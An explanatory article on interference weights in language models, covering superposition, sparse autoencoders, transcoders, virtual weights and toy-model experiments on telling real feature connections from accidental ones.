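# Interference weights: why they obstruct global circuit analysis of language models

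## What are features, virtual weights and global circuits?

Interference weights are connections between the features of a neural network that do nothing for the network's predictions, or make them worse. They exist because a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features and the connections between them overlap. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and its most ambitious aim is a readable description of a whole language model that holds for any text. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to that aim. Their paper is an informal note from the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

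### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer adds to that vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and what the earlier layers have added. The model uses the final vector to compute a score, the logit, for each token that might come next. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from the stream through one linear map and "writes" to it by adding the result of another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

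Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes information from the vectors of some tokens and adds it to the vector of another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains that two matrices describe a head: the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what information it moves.

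MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, its neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. The nonlinear function causes most of the difficulty in tracing a computation through the layer.

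### Features in superposition

Most neurons in language models have no single meaning, which makes them poor units for a wiring diagram. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron in a classic vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A strong connection from such a neuron is hard to interpret because it might concern the citations, the Korean text or neither.

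So researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one interpretable property of the input, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value. They say a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to give, and they offer three working ones. In practice, researchers also use the word for the units of a trained dictionary, which are estimates of these directions.

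Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout along one of these picks up a little of the others. The smallest case has two features in one dimension, where a positive number represents the first feature and a negative number represents the second. If only the first is present, with value 0.8, the stored number is 0.8 and a ReLU recovers it exactly. If only the second is present, with value 0.5, the stored number is −0.5, and flipping the sign before the ReLU recovers 0.5. If both are present with these values, the stored number is 0.3, so the first feature is read as 0.3 instead of 0.8 and the second as 0 instead of 0.5.

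The scheme is therefore worthwhile only when the two features rarely occur together, as when features are sparse, meaning absent on most inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this two-feature case, the share of the features' variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become sparser, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

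Networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. In "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), small networks were trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other, but when they were sparse, it kept more than two and tolerated the interference. The paper says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Still, there is a strong reason to expect crowding in the residual stream, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, as do the neurons in later layers.

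Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features, which don't interfere with each other, also give every neuron several meanings when they are rotated away from the neuron axes.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

Researchers usually estimate a model's feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats the task as sparse dictionary learning, which means finding a set of directions such that each activation vector is a combination of only a few of them. Each unit has an encoder vector, which determines how active the unit is, and a decoder vector, which the unit adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*,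 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's short notice of that work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports that 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

It is unclear how far such a dictionary can be trusted. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the model uses.

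Even a perfect SAE would leave circuit work with a gap, because it describes activations at one place in the model and not the computation between two places. Suppose one SAE covers the input of an MLP layer and another covers its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the standard estimate of how much an earlier feature with activation *z* contributes to a later one with activation *z′*:

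z × ∂z′/∂z = z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

Here *y* is the activation of the MLP between them. The factor ∂y/∂z varies with the input because the nonlinearity switches off different neurons on different inputs. The result therefore describes the connection on one input and doesn't give a general value for it. Going through the neurons by hand doesn't solve this, because an SAE feature is usually a dense mixture of many neurons.

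A transcoder removes the obstacle by replacing the MLP layer. It has nearly the same form as an SAE, but its training target is the layer's output instead of a copy of its own input:

TC(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. The nonlinearity is now inside each feature. The direct path from one feature to a feature in a later transcoder has no further nonlinear step, because the residual stream only adds its inputs together.

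Transcoder features seem no less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, an open language model, without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The sample is small and the judges invented the transcoder method, so the result doesn't support a much stronger claim than "no less interpretable".

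*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. This shortens chains of features. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. But if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the CLT misdescribes how it works.

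Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with CLT features gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had ten million features, and the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy ones on which it was at least 80% confident. Any circuit read from a CLT directly describes the replacement model, and only indirectly the original.

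### Virtual weights

Transcoders allow the direct connection between two features to be expressed as a single number. The idea goes back to the 2021 framework. Because the residual stream is linear, multiplying the matrix by which one layer writes to it and the matrix by which a later layer reads from it gives "virtual weights" between the two layers, even if they are far apart. For two transcoder features, the virtual weight is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector (what it writes) and the later feature's encoder vector (what it reads). Dunefsky and colleagues express the earlier feature's contribution to the later one as its activation on a given input times this inner product, which is the same for all inputs.

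A CLT feature writes at several layers, so its decoder vectors have to be added up first. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* as

V(s, t) = [ Σ dec(s, ℓ) ] · enc(t), summed over the layers ℓ with layer(s) ≤ ℓ < layer(t)

where dec(s, ℓ) is what *s* writes at layer ℓ and enc(t) is what *t* reads. The sum stops just before the target's own layer because the target reads the stream before the MLP of that layer has added anything.

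Take a residual stream with three dimensions, a source at layer 1 and a target at layer 3. Say the source writes (0.6, 0.2, 0.0) at layer 1, (0.3, −0.1, 0.4) at layer 2 and (0.0, 0.5, 0.9) at layer 3. The last vector arrives too late to count. The first two add up to (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). If the target's encoder vector is (1.0, −0.5, 0.5), the virtual weight is

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.9 − 0.05 + 0.2 = 1.05

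On a prompt where the source has activation 2, it adds 2.1 to the target's input. It adds nothing on a prompt where it is inactive, although the weight is 1.05 in both cases. Whether the target becomes active also depends on its other inputs and its threshold.

Such numbers can be informative. Taking the same product with token embeddings in place of a decoder vector gives each token's direct effect on a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, an early open model from OpenAI. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. From these tokens, the researchers could guess what the feature responds to without running the model on any text.

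Virtual weights in this sense exclude the effects of attention. A feature can also influence another feature at a different token through attention heads, but the size of that influence depends on where the heads attend in the given prompt, so no single fixed number can describe it.

### Global circuits

A circuit is, loosely, the part of a network that computes some features from earlier ones, though *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes the term as fuzzy. Global circuit analysis looks for circuits that hold on every input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) compare this hope to reading a computer program, whose text stays the same whatever data it runs on. The units must mean the same thing on every input, and the edges between them must be valid on every input. An edge need not always be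 in use, just as not every line of a program runs every time, but whenever its source is active, its actual effect must match its stated one.

An attribution graph explains only one prompt. It traces how the features active on that prompt contributed to one another and to the output, but it doesn't show what happens on other prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of this limit. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames helped to activate some later feature. This doesn't establish whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the later feature stays off in some sentences where the Polish feature is active. Safety work is often concerned with the sentences that weren't tested.

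Virtual weights are natural candidates for the edges of a global circuit because they are fixed and each takes only a multiplication to compute, but many of them mean nothing. Ameisen and colleagues found meaningful connections in arithmetic, where features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Most of the other global connections they examined were hard to understand. They used ten million features for the 18-layer model. If those features were spread evenly over its 17 MLP layers, there would be about 47 trillion pairs in which one feature is upstream of the other. Each pair has a virtual weight, which is zero only if the two vectors happen to be exactly perpendicular.

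## How does sharing directions create unwanted weights?

When features outnumber dimensions, most virtual weights are nonzero, whether or not they help reduce the training loss. A short note by Chris Olah, published by Anthropic in May 2023, gives a rule for how overlap between features leads to overlap between weights, which he calls weight superposition.

### From overlapping features to overlapping weights

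Olah imagines "ideal weights" between the features of two layers, as if every feature had a dimension to itself. Let W\*(i, j) be the ideal strength with which feature j of the first layer influences feature i of the second. The actual layers have fewer dimensions than features, so feature j has only a direction x_j in the first space and feature i a direction y_i in the second. Storing one ideal weight takes a matrix that responds to x_j by producing y_i. The tensor product of the two directions, y_i ⊗ x_j, is such a matrix: its entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of y_i times the b-th number of x_j. The network's matrix is the sum of these, each multiplied by its ideal weight:

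W = Σ W\*(i, j) · (y_i ⊗ x_j), summed over all i and j

To get the virtual weight from feature l to feature k, feed x_l into this matrix and read the result along y_k:

V(k, l) = Σ W\*(i, j) · (y_k · y_i) · (x_j · x_l)

If all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, every term except the one with i = k and j = l is zero, so V equals W\*. Otherwise, each ideal weight also contributes to other virtual weights. Each contribution is the ideal weight times the overlap between the sources and the overlap between the targets. The product of these overlaps is the inner product of the two tensor products, so weights interfere by the same rule as features.

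Suppose the only ideal weight runs from feature A to feature P, with strength 1. An unrelated feature B overlaps A by 0.3, and in the next layer an unrelated feature Q overlaps P by 0.4. The formula then gives three extra virtual weights: 0.3 from B to P, 0.4 from A to Q, and 0.12 from B to Q. These weights are real, not measurement errors, because P receives input whenever B is active.

The leak helps when the network needs a weak positive connection from B to Q, because the stored connection from A to P supplies some of it. Olah remarks that weights seem capable of this "constructive interference", whereas interference between features always seems harmful. He describes all of this as preliminary thinking.

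### Why the overlaps cannot all be zero

Rearranging the directions can move the unwanted weights around but can't eliminate them. Suppose *n* features should each pass on their own value through *d* dimensions without affecting one another. The ideal table of weights is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The actual table is the product of an *n* × *d* matrix (the directions that read) and a *d* × *n* matrix (the directions that write), so it has rank at most *d*, meaning that at most *d* of its rows are independent. A table with nonzero numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank *n*. So if *n* is larger than *d* and every diagonal entry is nonzero, some entries off the diagonal must also be nonzero.

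There is also a minimum for their size. Take *n* directions of length 1 and write down the table of their overlaps. Its diagonal adds up to *n*, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues, and at most *d* of these are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the *d* eigenvalues are equal, and it then comes to *n*²/*d*. The diagonal accounts for *n* of this, and the remainder falls on the *n*(*n* − 1) other entries. Their root-mean-square size is therefore at least

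√( (n − d) / (d(n − 1)) )

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the size of a toy model that Olah and colleagues trained in 2025, this minimum is about 0.20.

Training can still affect which features overlap. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, and the features formed small groups such as opposed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Groups in perpendicular subspaces don't interfere with each other. A feature in an opposed pair points directly away from its partner, an overlap of −1, and doesn't overlap any feature outside the pair. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are so neat partly because of a quirk of the toy model.

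### Five features in two dimensions

One of Elhage and colleagues' five-feature networks arranged its feature directions in a pentagon, which is small enough to check by hand. All the features were equally important, and each was active on 5% of inputs. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Directions two steps apart are at 144° and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The table of virtual weights has 25 entries, but the task needs only the five on the diagonal.

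When feature 1 is on with value 1, its neighbours, features 2 and 5, each receive 0.309, while features 3 and 4 receive −0.809. The ReLU sets the negative inputs to zero, and a bias of −0.309 cancels the neighbours' inputs. The bias also lowers the output for feature 1 from 1 to 0.691, but longer feature vectors can make up for this. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks had both a slight negative bias and longer vectors.

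The arrangement can fail when two features are on at once. These are the readings with the bias in place and vectors of length 1:

| Features that are on | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 (two steps apart) | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, feature 1 is off, but its neighbours, features 2 and 5, are on. Feature 1 receives 0.618 from them, and the bias removes only half of that, leaving a reading of 0.309. Features 2 and 5 push each other below zero (1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118), so feature 1 is the only feature with a nonzero reading.

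### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

In a large model, accidental weights are hard to tell from real ones. Suppose a model represents 10,000 unrelated features as random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. The overlap between any two directions is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. Its magnitude exceeds 0.1 for about 0.16% of pairs, so each feature overlaps about 16 of the 9,999 others by more than 0.1.

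Suppose one of its connections is real and has a weight of 0.1. Its size doesn't distinguish it from the 16 accidental weights. A real weight of 0.2 would still stand out, because an accidental overlap that large is more than six standard deviations from zero. So only the strongest real connections can be distinguished from accidental ones by size.

Better packing would hardly reduce the overlap, because the minimum root-mean-square overlap for this case is 0.0300 and random directions already achieve 0.0316. Adding features creates more large overlaps. With ten million random directions in the same space, nearly 16,000 would overlap a given one by more than 0.1. Real features aren't random, and related ones may well point in similar directions, so real overlaps are probably less evenly spread.

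### Why training leaves such weights in place

Training adjusts matrix entries and can't set each virtual weight separately. A matrix between two layers of 1,000 dimensions has a million entries, but 10,000 features on each side of it have 100 million virtual weights between them. Any change that removes one unwanted weight also changes many others. Such a change is worthwhile only if the unwanted weight does noticeable harm, and most do very little.

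One reason is that sparse features rarely occur together. If the five features of the pentagon are independent and each is on for 5% of inputs, exactly one is on for about 20% of inputs, and the harmful case, where two features two steps apart are on, occurs for about 1%. If each is on for only 1% of inputs, these shares fall to about 5% and 0.05%. Making features rarer reduces the harm much faster than the benefit. Elhage and colleagues make the same point by splitting the loss into one term for each number of active features. As features become sparser, the term for a single active feature outweighs those for several, and in that term a ReLU prevents negative overlaps from adding to the loss.

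Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features. Every input activated two features from one set and none from the other, so features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the two sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. This pattern would be expected if training limits only the overlaps that cause errors.

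Thresholds also help limit the effect of unwanted weights. A target stays off until its total input is high enough, so a small unwanted contribution usually changes nothing. Olah and colleagues found no neat geometry in another of their toy models, where each feature was on for one input in a thousand, but the interference weights all stayed below a ceiling. A single bias can cancel everything below such a ceiling, which may be why it forms.

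An unwanted weight can also be harmless because another path cancels it. For example, a feature for Python code might have an accidental weight of 0.3 to a feature for recipes. Whenever the Python feature is active, so is a feature for computer code in general, which has a weight of −0.5 to the recipe feature. If both are equally active, the recipe feature stays off. While it is off, a small change to the accidental weight has no effect on the output, so removing the weight would not reduce the training loss. The table of virtual weights still shows a strong connection from Python code to recipes.

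### How much computation fits

The formula for V gives a rough estimate of how many ideal weights a matrix can hold. Suppose it stores *M* ideal weights of strength 1 between features with random directions in *d* dimensions. Each one changes an unrelated virtual weight by the product of two overlaps, typically 1/√*d* × 1/√*d* = 1/*d*, with a random sign. Together these changes sum to about √*M*/*d*. The noise is therefore as strong as the ideal weights once *M* reaches *d*², the number of entries in the matrix.

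Theorists have reached limits of about this size for computation in superposition, in which a network computes more features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of *m* on-or-off features, only a few of which are on at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and becomes active if at least two of them are on, so the layer doesn't need a separate neuron for each pair. The AND of two features is then the average activation of the neurons that receive both. Other active features change the activations of some of these neurons, but averaging keeps the error small.

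Over many layers, such errors could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, and proved that a network of width *d* can then emulate a logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. They cite experiments on GPT2-small, in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output, as weak evidence that real models also correct errors.

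They also proved that the AND of every pair of features can be read off a wide enough layer with random weights. So even when a combination of two features is readable and has sizeable weights leading to it, training may not have created it, and the model may not use it.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network with *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* ANDs of features, whatever its architecture. For a network to compute a chosen list of ANDs, its parameters must encode which two features go into each one. With a million features there are about 500 billion pairs, so each choice takes about 39 bits, and a million ANDs take 39 million bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, a single square matrix needs at least 2,200 neurons on a side. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit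 if only a few features are on at once. A network can store far more features than it can compute, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

When a matrix with a million entries connects 10,000 features on one side to 10,000 on the other, there are 100 million virtual weights, and at most about one in a hundred of them can be an independent part of the computation.

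*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks packed into a large one. It concluded that the number that fits depends on how many parameters the large network has, not how many neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong, because errors in the construction grow too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) fixed this with a different embedding. If the large network has width *D*, each small one has width *w*, and *z* of them are active at a time, the number that fits is roughly (*D*/*w*)²/*z*², again ignoring logarithmic factors.

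The noise that Linsefors and Bushnaq describe comes from interference weights. Active circuits leak a little signal into circuits that should be off. The weights of those circuits are still in the matrix, so they process the leaked signal and pass it back to the active circuits in the next layer. The noise therefore grows with the total number of circuits the network stores, including those that are off. Linsefors and Bushnaq limit it by using the flat part of the ReLU, which blocks small signals at every neuron that no active circuit is using.

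*Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up by the same team, tested the construction with hand-written weights. The large network was 1,000 neurons wide and each circuit needed four neurons per layer, so 250 circuits would fit without superposition. Leaving out constants and the number of active circuits, the formula gives a capacity of 62,500 circuits, but in practice even 557 were hard to fit. Each circuit had to rotate a pair of numbers by a fixed angle at each layer, and the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for only three of the five rotations. Once errors were large enough to switch on neurons that should have been inactive, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons.

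The test used a general method with little error correction, so a trained network might do better. Still, it shows how far a result for infinitely wide networks can be from the performance of a network 1,000 neurons wide. Bushnaq adds that in his early attempts to decompose GPT-2 Small, he has rarely found more circuit pieces than there are neurons in a layer. If that holds up, global circuit analysis would be easier, because there would be fewer real connections to find and, by the estimate above, less noise around each.

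For a single layer, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated more exactly how wide a vector of superposed features must be for separate readout units to compute the AND of every pair. If *k* features are active in *d* dimensions, the noise in each reading is about √(*k*/*d*). For 10,000 features, ten of them active, their approximate formulas give a width between about 1,150 and 1,850 dimensions, depending on how strictly one counts errors and how well one sets the threshold. The best threshold requires about a third less width than a threshold halfway between the readings for one and two active features. These widths don't include the 50 million readout units, one for each pair.

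It is less clear whether trained networks compute this way. The theoretical constructions mostly use sparse weights, so that each neuron receives few irrelevant inputs, but Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs AND task. Linsefors has very preliminary results that may explain the difference. Her one-layer toy models also learned dense connections, but switched to sparse ones when she added noise to the input, as earlier layers would. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which gives each output its own group of neurons and lets the groups overlap, later appeared in small networks trained normally.

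The choice of training loss may also matter. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue that a toy task called compressed computation probably doesn't involve computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it probably does when the loss is based on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily than the usual square.

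### When one weight does two jobs

Olah's tensor-product rule assumes that the network's matrix is a sum with one term for each ideal weight. In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues doubt that this is always true. In their counterexample, a network must double two features but has only one dimension to store them in. It stores them in opposite directions, +1 and −1. A single weight of 2 then doubles both, so a stored 0.8 becomes 1.6 and a stored −0.5 becomes −1.0.

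The sum gives the wrong answer here. Each feature contributes 2, from either 2 × (+1) × (+1) or 2 × (−1) × (−1), so the rule predicts a weight of 4. But the interference between the two ideal weights is entirely constructive, and a single weight of 2 is enough to double both features. Olah and colleagues suggest that in such cases the combination may be closer to a maximum than to a sum. Features that are not exact opposites can partly share a weight, which is harder to describe.

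If sharing is often nonlinear, some natural ways of recovering the ideal weights will fail. Compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements, only works if the measurements are linear. Methods that split a network's parameters into a sum of components make a similar assumption. The counterexample also poses a problem for deleting interference, because its one stored number produces all four virtual weights. The two wanted weights, from each feature to itself, are 2, and the two unwanted weights, from each feature to the other, are −2. Changing the stored number to weaken the unwanted pair weakens the wanted pair by the same amount.

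## What counts as an interference weight, and can toy models show one?

To delete interference weights, we first need a way to identify them. The earliest evidence for them in a language model was indirect and came from plots of one feature's connections at a time.

### Connections that two models share

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers, A and B, that differed only in their random seed, and used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each. In a one-layer model, a feature of the MLP layer affects the logits almost linearly, so its effect can be described by one number for each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues call these numbers logit weights. They are virtual weights from features to tokens. To compute them, one multiplies the feature's direction by the MLP's output matrix, then by an approximation of the model's normalisation step, and then by the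 matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, so only the differences between a feature's weights matter, and the researchers shifted each feature's weights to have a median of zero.

The features reach the logits through the MLP layer's neurons and then the residual stream, where the features are even more crowded, so interference weights should appear along this path.

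One feature in model A responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. A histogram of the feature's logit weights has a large hump at zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The small hump contains Arabic characters and the fragments the model assembles them from. A Hebrew feature has a similar histogram, with Hebrew characters in the small hump.

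As a further check, Bricken and colleagues searched model B for the feature whose activity best matched that of A's Arabic feature, and found one with a correlation of 0.91. They then plotted each token's logit weight in A against its logit weight in B. The Arabic tokens clustered in the top right corner, with large positive weights in both models. The other tokens formed a cloud around zero, where their weights in the two models were only weakly related.

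Both models learned from the same data, so a connection that improves predictions should appear in both. A connection that results only from how the features share directions should differ between them, because that arrangement depends on the random seed. Bricken and colleagues therefore suggested that the cloud consists of "weight interference", and that training might have set all of those weights to zero if not for superposition.

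A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, also had a close match in model B, with a correlation of 0.85, and a second hump of base64 tokens. But the weights of base64 tokens extended gradually into the main hump. Bricken and colleagues point out that Arabic characters occur almost only in Arabic script, whereas the token "fr" occurs in base64 strings and is also an abbreviation for French. The correct increase in the logit of "fr" may well be small. Some real weights may therefore be no larger than the accidental weights around them.

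These plots don't establish that any particular weight is useless. Their colours come from a rule about which tokens belong to a script, not from measuring what each weight does. Bricken and colleagues switched off the whole Arabic feature, which made predictions of Arabic characters worse, but they didn't remove single weights from the central hump, so some of those weights might be small, useful adjustments. Dictionary features are also only estimates, and two matched features that differ slightly would have different weights even without interference. A toy model avoids both problems, because the researcher chooses the features and knows which connections the task needs.

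### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues give two definitions, and both start from the table *U* of observed virtual weights.

One compares each observed weight with its ideal weight. Interference is the difference:

U(i, j) = U_ideal(i, j) + U_interference(i, j)

If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2. In a toy model, the ideal weights follow from the task. To find them in a language model, researchers would have to give every pair of features its own adjustable weight and train the enlarged network, which Olah and colleagues call the lifted model.

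The other definition uses the loss. It sets one virtual weight to zero, leaves everything else alone, and measures the change:

ΔL(i, j) = loss with U(i, j) set to zero − loss of the unchanged network

If ΔL is positive, the network predicts worse without the weight, so the weight is real. If ΔL is zero or negative, it is an interference weight. Measured values are rarely exactly zero, so applying the definition requires a threshold. In one test, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if ΔL was above 0.0001.

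The ideal-weight definition splits every weight into a real part and an interference part, while the loss definition classifies each whole weight as either real or interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the loss definition for its measurements in a trained transformer because it aims to classify individual weights.

### How they can disagree about one weight

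Suppose that feature A stands for French text and feature B for French poetry. A later feature Q should have the same value as A. Half of the inputs are French prose, where only A is on, and half are French poetry, where both are on. Each feature has value 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The ideal weights are 1 from A to Q and 0 from B to Q, since no other pair is right for both kinds of text. But because of superposition, the network's actual weights are 0.7 from A and 0.3 from B.

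| Input | Correct value of Q | Value with both weights | Value without the weight from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| French poetry | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The whole weight from B is interference by the ideal-weight definition, because its ideal value is zero. But it is a real weight by the loss definition, because removing it raises the average squared error from 0.045 to 0.09. The weight from B makes up for a weight from A that is too small.

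The loss definition can also class a weight as harmful when it has exactly its ideal value. Suppose Q should receive 0.2 from A and nothing from another feature, C, but the observed weights are 0.2 from A and 0.3 from C. A occurs only together with C, while C also occurs alone. When both are on, Q receives 0.5 instead of 0.2. Without the weight from A, it would receive 0.3, which is closer to the correct value, so the loss definition classes that weight as harmful.

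In both examples, whether a weight counts as interference under the loss definition depends on the other weights in the network, so it is risky to add up results for single weights. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, object that ΔL ignores what happens when several weights change at once. Suppose two sources that are always on together each send 2/3 to a target that should receive 1. The target receives 4/3, which is too much by 1/3. If either weight is removed, it receives 2/3, which is too little by 1/3. The squared error is the same, so ΔL is zero for each weight and both count as interference. Removing both leaves the target with nothing, which makes the error, before squaring, three times as large.

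The ideal-weight definition avoids this problem because it considers the whole table at once, but the table of ideal weights is hard to obtain.

### Why retraining doesn't simply reveal the ideal weights

Olah and colleagues first describe interference weights as those that would disappear if someone fine-tuned the lifted model. They then add three caveats.

Imperfect features can make interference weights slightly useful. The Hebrew feature in model A, for example, is also weakly active on some other scripts. On text in those scripts, a stray weight from this feature to Arabic tokens could improve a few predictions, so fine-tuning would slightly favor keeping it. Removing it would require a small penalty on the weights.

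Fine-tuning can also change the features. The lifted model has far more capacity than the original, so training several of its matrices at once may put new features in superposition. The weights would then no longer connect the features the researchers set out to study.

A last caveat is that fine-tuning might add connections that the smaller network never represented, or restore real weights that superposition had shrunk. The "ideal" table may then describe a better network than the one under study. Both changes are consistent with the definition of ideal weights, but Olah and colleagues call them counterintuitive.

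A short calculation shows why real weights shrink. Suppose a target should equal a source's value, *x*, but the network can only read *x* plus noise from other features. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to *x*. If the weight is *w*, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² · S + w² · N

where *S* is the average of *x*² and *N* is the average square of the noise. The best weight is *w* = *S*/(*S* + *N*). If the noise is a third as strong as the signal by this measure, the best weight is 0.75, although the ideal weight is 1. The missing 0.25 counts as interference under the ideal-weight definition. Under the loss definition, the weight is simply real.

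Because of these problems, Olah and colleagues suggest learning a mask instead, which assigns each virtual weight a factor that sets how much of it to keep. A small penalty pushes the factors towards zero. They cite Drori's *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (2025), which limits each feature to a few connections from earlier ones. A mask whose factors lie between 0 and 1 can't strengthen a shrunken weight or create a connection where the observed weight is zero.

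Both definitions are impractical to apply to every weight of a large model. Ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs. At two bytes per weight, the full table would take up 200 terabytes, and finding the ideal weights would also require training the table on a large amount of data. The loss definition needs much less memory, but it requires a separate loss measurement for every weight. Olah and colleagues think both could still be feasible for small samples of weights in real models. In a toy model with 10,000 virtual weights, measuring all of them is easy.

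### A circuit that copies its input

For their first experiment, Olah and colleagues reused the 2022 toy model, in which a matrix *W* compresses the features and its transpose expands them again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Elhage and colleagues had used this network to study how features are arranged. Olah and colleagues instead treated it as a very simple circuit that connects each feature only to itself. The virtual weights are the entries of *U* = *W*ᵀ*W*, and ideally *U* would be the identity matrix.

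The network had 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature was on for 2% of inputs, so an average input had two features on. The task needs only 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because an undertrained network's plots looked more like the language model's.

They then measured ΔL for the weights and used it to colour a histogram of *U*. The result looked much like the histogram for the Hebrew feature, although the toy histogram pools the weights of all features. Its colours show each weight's measured effect on the loss, whereas those in the Hebrew histogram mark tokens that fit the researchers' interpretation of the feature.

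A second toy network, trained from a different random seed and so with different starting weights and sampled data, also reproduced the scatter plot. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. When Olah and colleagues trained the networks for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree.

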